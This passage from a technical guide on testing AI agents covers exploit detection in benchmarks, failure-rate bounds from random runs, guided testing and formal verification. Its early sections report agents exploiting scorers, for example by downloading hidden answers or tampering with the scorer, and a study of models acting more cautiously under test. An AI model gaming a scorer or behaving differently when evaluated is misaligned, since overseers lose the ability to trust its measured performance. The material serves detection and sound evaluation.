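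Thaman's results suggest that exploits are predictable to some extent. All 13 models exploited more often on harder versions of the tasks, where an honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The highest rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%, and the two models with no exploits on the standard tasks had rates of 1.2% and 1.8% on the harder ones. In chains of linked tasks, the rate also rose sharply at the fifth step, the first one where agents couldn't check their own work. A model trained to predict exploits could use both task difficulty and whether agents can check their work as features. Thaman didn't train one, so we don't know how accurate it would be.

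*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds known exploits into text-based games, so that a program can determine with certainty whether an agent used them. The resulting labels could train a model to find exploits, though it might still miss ones that nobody had planted.

#### Inspecting the task instead of the score

Testers can also look for exploits before any agent runs. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads a task's files and settings and traces how an agent could influence its own score. For example, the tool checks whether the agent can reach the hidden answers or change something the scorer relies on.

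BenchShield inspected each task in three benchmarks five times. Depending on the benchmark, it found every step of 77% to 100% of the exploits that people had confirmed in public runs. An earlier tool, BenchJack, found 23% to 94%. A single BenchShield inspection found 66% to 95% on average and cost about $2 per task, so it could be cheaper than running the agent once.

An inspection shows that an exploit is possible, but not whether an agent used it. In one task, agents had to work out which records referred to the same customer. Two agents received full marks, one by building a working solution from the data provided and the other by downloading the hidden answers and submitting them in the required format.

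To tell such runs apart, BenchShield records what happens in the computing environment as well as what the agent writes. It classified 126 of 144 test runs, 121 of them correctly. It flagged three honest runs as exploits but never labeled an exploit as a valid run. A language model that saw only the transcript and the official result was right 36% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues also estimated that running the scorer in a separate environment would have prevented four types of exploit, including access to hidden answers and tampering with the scorer, each in 82% to 95% of the tasks it affected. But none of the six measures they studied could fix a scorer that accepts the wrong kind of solution, or one that awards a pass when it breaks down. Comparing results with a stricter score is still useful for those faults.

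### When the model learns to predict the exploit

The main limit of score-based checks is that a performance model learns from whatever scores it receives. If the agent was already using an exploit when the log was made, the model treats the inflated scores as normal.

In the programming example, the agent passed 17 of 20 speed tasks by the official tests. Suppose a model trained on runs without exploits predicts a pass rate of 30%. The tester would then expect six passes, with a standard deviation of about two, so 17 is more than five standard deviations above the prediction. If the model were instead trained on the exploited runs, it would predict a pass rate of 85%, or 17 passes. The residual would be zero, and the tester would miss the exploit.

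*DualEval* includes a version of this experiment. The false passes were harder to detect when abilities and difficulties were estimated from the altered results instead of the original ones, because the false passes made the models look stronger and the tasks easier. Detection was still better than chance. *ConStat* has a similar weakness, since contaminated models in the comparison group raise the expected score and make the test less likely to flag any model.

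An exploit is hardest to detect when it works on every task, because an agent using it would look like a very capable agent. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in models that behave more safely during a test than they normally would. They told models to be as cautious as possible, either on every question or only on some. A check for unlikely combinations of answers caught at least 80% of the models that were cautious only on some questions, while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. It missed most of the models that were cautious on every question, because their answers looked like those of a model that really was more cautious.

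It helps to keep a model trained on trusted early results, as Li and colleagues recommend for *DualEval*. But such a model goes out of date as agents improve. A better agent scores above the old predictions, so its legitimate successes would fill the list of suspected exploits.

The strict score can separate real improvement from exploitation, because only real improvement should raise both scores. The tester needs to keep collecting strict scores and training on them, including for runs whose official scores look normal. This works only while the strict check is harder to exploit than the official one. Thaman expects agents to find subtler exploits as they improve, so the strict check will need updating.

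## How much random or exhaustive testing to keep

Exhaustive testing runs the agent on every configuration, so it needs no performance model, but few tasks are small enough for it. For the rest, testers have to decide how many runs to select using the model and how many to select at random.

### When a tester can try everything

Parking has 20 goal slots and 2^19 arrangements of parked cars in the other slots, which makes 10,485,760 cases. At ten seconds per run, trying them all would take more than three years on one simulator, or about 29 hours on a thousand.

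But all of those runs start the car from the same position and heading. Allowing eight headings and every pair of whole-number coordinates gives 1,848 possible starts and about 19 billion cases. The thousand simulators would need six years to run them, and the car could still fail at a heading between two of the tested ones. Xu and colleagues call exhaustive testing infeasible for spaces like this.

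A tester can still try every combination of a few parameters. For example, the slots next to the goal probably matter more than distant ones, so a tester could try every goal slot with its neighbours full or empty, which takes at most 80 combinations. With eight headings, that is 640 runs, or less than two hours on one simulator. The results apply only to those 640 cases, but they ensure that the search hasn't overlooked an obvious one.

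Some tasks are small enough to check completely. In the game Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a grid of ice, usually 16 squares, without stepping into a hole. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives the example of an agent that makes the same move as an expert on every square except one, where it heads for a hole. Its average agreement with the expert would look nearly perfect, but checking every square exposes the mistake. If the agent avoids the holes from every starting square and the ice isn't slippery, the tester has proved that it never falls in on this map. The proof doesn't cover maps with holes in other places.

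On slippery ice, the agent sometimes slides in a direction it didn't choose. If the tester knows how often this happens, a program can get the agent's move on every square, record where each move may lead, and calculate the exact probability of falling in. This is called probabilistic model checking. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) notes that analysing every move the game allows, instead of only the moves the agent makes, runs out of memory sooner and gives only bounds on the agent's performance.

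If the tester doesn't know how often the agent slides, one successful run from each square is weak evidence that the agent is safe there. An agent that falls in 10% of the time from some square will pass a single run 90% of the time. Biagiola and Tonella ran each driving configuration ten times, but even ten passes out of ten are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% in that configuration.

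### What a clean record supports

That 26% comes from the same calculation as the earlier 3/ε rule, read the other way round. After *n* clean random runs, the upper limit on the failure rate *r* is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05

Since ln 0.05 is about −3, for small *r* this gives

*r* ≈ 3/*n*

A thousand random runs without a failure therefore support a failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. For ten runs, the approximation gives a limit of 30% and the exact formula gives 26%. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, the test would come out clean at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this particular agent has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

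For 90% confidence the 3 becomes 2.3, and for 99% it becomes 4.6. If the test has failures, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 4.7/*n* after one failure and 6.3/*n* after two.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact version of this calculation to help customers decide whether to accept an agent when the vendor keeps its inner workings secret. 45 runs without a failure certify a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. A run counts as a failure if the agent misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit. If only safety violations counted, an agent could get a perfect record by ending every run immediately.

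The rule requires independent runs, so GS and colleagues reset the simulator and draw a new starting state and new noise each time. It also assumes that nobody picked the test because it came out well. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of an agent, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and gives each one 300 random runs. Each version has a 5% chance of finishing with no failures, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 20 will. If the developer reports only that version, its result is very weak evidence of a failure rate below 1%. Testing the chosen version again on new random runs would fix this.

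#### Why clean guided runs don't count the same way

If a tester runs the 1,000 roads that a model ranks as hardest and the car passes them all, the 3/*n* rule can't be used to estimate its failure rate in ordinary use, because the other roads had no chance of being selected. The result is reassuring if the model is good, since the car has passed unusually hard tests. But the tester couldn't tell from the result alone whether the model had picked easy roads by mistake.

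A limit is possible if the tester drew the configurations at random with known probabilities. Let *W* be the largest importance weight that any configuration could have. A clean record shows that the agent fails on less than about 3/*n* of the guided draws, and each of those failures can count for at most *W*, so

*r* < 3*W*/*n*

The largest weight in the earlier example with a missed region was 4.15, so 1,000 clean guided runs would support a limit of only about 1.2%, four times the limit from 1,000 clean random runs.

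### Mixing random runs into a guided test

Uesato and colleagues suggest running random and guided testing in parallel. The tester uses the random estimate if the agent fails in several of the random runs, and the guided estimate otherwise. In the worst case, this takes twice as many runs as random testing alone.

Keeping some random runs limits how much time a bad model can waste, but it doesn't prevent a bad estimate. When failures are too rare for the random runs to find, the tester has to rely on the guided estimate, which may have missed a whole region. It's better to report both results, for example "an estimated 1 failure in 10,000, and at most 30 in 10,000 according to 1,000 random runs without a failure", so the reader can see how much of the claim depends on the model.

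Another safeguard is to draw a fixed share *L* of the tests from the ordinary distribution *p*(*x*) and the rest from the guided distribution *g*(*x*). The combined proposal is

*q*(*x*) = *L* *p*(*x*) + (1 − *L*) *g*(*x*)

Since *q*(*x*) is never less than *L* *p*(*x*), the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) is never more than 1/*L*. With a 20% random share, no failure can count for more than five. If the guided part uses the square-root rule, the weight is

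*w*(*x*) = 1 / (*L* + (1 − *L*) √*m*(*x*)/*A*)

where *m*(*x*) is the model's prediction and *A* is the average of √*m*(*x*) over ordinary configurations. The tester uses this formula for every run, whichever distribution it came from.

The cap also limits how much the estimate can vary. Each run adds *w*(*x*) to the total if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't. Because *w*(*x*) is at most 1/*L*, the average square of this contribution is at most *r*/*L*. The estimate from *n* mixed runs is therefore at least about as precise as one from *Ln* random runs. A 20% random share provides this protection and leaves 80% of the runs for guided testing, so it is worth keeping.

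But keeping a share of random runs restores only the power that random testing already had. If no run fails, putting *W* = 1/*L* into the formula above gives a limit of 3/(*Ln*), the same limit that the random runs give alone. With 1,000 runs and a 20% random share, the limit is 1.5%.

In the missed-region example, a random run has a 0.05% chance (half of 0.1%) of landing in the region and failing there, so it takes about 6,000 random runs (3/0.0005) to have a 95% chance of finding a failure there. If the model steers the guided runs away from the region, a test with a 20% random share needs 30,000 runs in total. With 1,000 runs in total, 200 of them random, the chance is about 10%.

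### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification proves a statement about every input in some range, including inputs that nobody has tried. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of proving that a robot with an obstacle directly ahead never chooses to drive forward, for any sensor readings within a given margin of error.

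Many verifiers calculate limits on a neural network's output from limits on its input. If the output limits are too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the input range and tries again on each part. It may find a proof or a set of sensor readings that makes the robot drive forward. It may also run out of time, because in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the size of the network.

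The networks in the field's annual competition give an idea of the scale. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, and a controller benchmark with just 275 parameters. It also lists an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but that doesn't mean the tools could prove much about it. For one benchmark, the organisers shrank two transformers to about 70,000 parameters because larger ones are so hard to verify. Language models are transformers with billions of parameters, and Marzari and colleagues describe verifying transformer-based agents as an open problem.

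Most of these proofs cover one decision at a time. Marzari and colleagues warn that an agent can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors add up. To cover a whole run, the verifier also needs a model of the environment, and the bounds it proves get looser with every step. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) instead uses statistical tests for robots, because they don't depend on a model of the environment or a particular agent design.

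Some methods map every input that leads to an unsafe decision, which would show a developer where the problem is. On a small collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. The faster method is clearly better for debugging, but it misses about a tenth of the unsafe region, which matters for a safety claim. A performance model can leave the same kind of gap.

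Even an exact proof can depend on rounding, because verifiers often reason about exact numbers while a computer rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the boundary may count as valid or invalid depending on how the computer runs the network.

### Statistical certificates for longer tasks

Statistical certificates work on agents of any size because they use only the results of runs, but they apply only to the conditions of the test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters for agents that can retry after failing.

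They consider tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps, where success is the outcome the tester fears. Suppose the task has four steps, and the tester starts the agent ten times at the beginning of each one. The agent fails all 40 times. The tester wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task in deployment.

The 40 failures are still consistent with an 8.8% chance of success at each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of about 0.006%. The record then supports the claim for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a single step as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the record supports the claim for just 10 attempts.

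Both figures depend on the assumption that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than it was in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test doesn't check this. The assumption could be false if the agent learns from its failures or gets help from a user.

When a harm is very rare, finding none in testing may be little evidence that a model is harmless. An AI model that does something harmful in one trial in 100,000 has a 99% chance of doing nothing harmful in 1,000 trials, and a harmless model would produce the same record. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that for any number of trials a tester can run, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is uninformative. Counting borderline cases as harmful can help, because it raises the rate, perhaps enough for the tests to detect.

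Learned guidance offers no comparable guarantee about the tests it skips, but it works on large agents and finds concrete failures that a developer can fix. A tester might therefore verify a small controller's most important decisions, use random runs to estimate an upper limit on the whole system's failure rate, and use a performance model to find out what goes wrong.

### Splitting a budget of 1,000 runs

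The best split depends on what the tester needs. To claim a failure rate below 0.3%, all 1,000 runs have to be random and clean. If the only purpose is debugging, 100 random runs may be enough. For a tester of the Parking agent who wants both repairs and a modest claim about safety, a reasonable plan is:

1. **100 random runs.** These give a rough base rate and may expose a badly wrong model. At the 1.4% failure rate from the rerun log, they should produce one or two failures.
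2. **450 guided runs, in nine batches of 50.** The best search in the study by Xu and colleagues found 14.5 new failures in 50 runs. Later batches will probably find fewer as the search uses up the easy ones.
3. **150 runs for retraining the performance model.** After every three guided batches, run the 50 configurations on which several copies of the model disagree most, then retrain it on all the results so far.
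4. **300 random runs on the repaired agent.** If they are all clean, they support a failure rate below 1%. An agent that still failed 1.4% of the time would have only about a 1.5% chance of passing them all.

The plan doesn't include retraining the agent, which can take thousands of runs. Biagiola and Tonella's Parking agent originally trained for 8,789 runs. If the final audit finds a failure and the developer repairs it, the tester needs to run a new audit.

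The results will often show that the split needs to change:

| Sign | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Guided runs fail no more often than random ones | The model has learned nothing useful about this agent | Pause the search and retrain the model on new random runs |
| Most guided failures are already in the training log, as with 33.0 of 36.8 in one driving search | The search stays too close to its starting points | Remove repeats before running them, or rank new random configurations |
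| The agent fails random runs that the model scored as safe | The model is missing a kind of failure | Move runs from the search to random testing and retraining |
| Each new batch finds new kinds of failure | The search is too short | Continue the search and postpone the final audit |
| Random runs find dozens of failures | Failures aren't rare | Repair those failures before spending more on guidance |

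### Judging someone else's report

A reader who has only the finished report can ask:

1. Which version of the agent did the testers run, and has the developer changed it since?
2. How many of the tests were random, and did they come from the conditions the agent will meet in use?
3. What counted as a failure, and how often did the testers repeat each configuration?
4. Does the failure rate come from random runs or from properly reweighted ones? If the testers reweighted, how large could a single weight be?
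5. If there were no failures, do the testers give an upper limit, or do they present the rate as zero?
6. How many failures were new, how many kinds were there, and could any agent have completed those tasks?
7. How many failures did the same number of random runs find?
8. Did the testers check the performance model against the final agent, or against stale labels from the training log?
9. How many other versions or test sets did they try before reporting this one?
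10. If they claim a proof, does it cover one decision or a whole run, and what does it assume about the environment?
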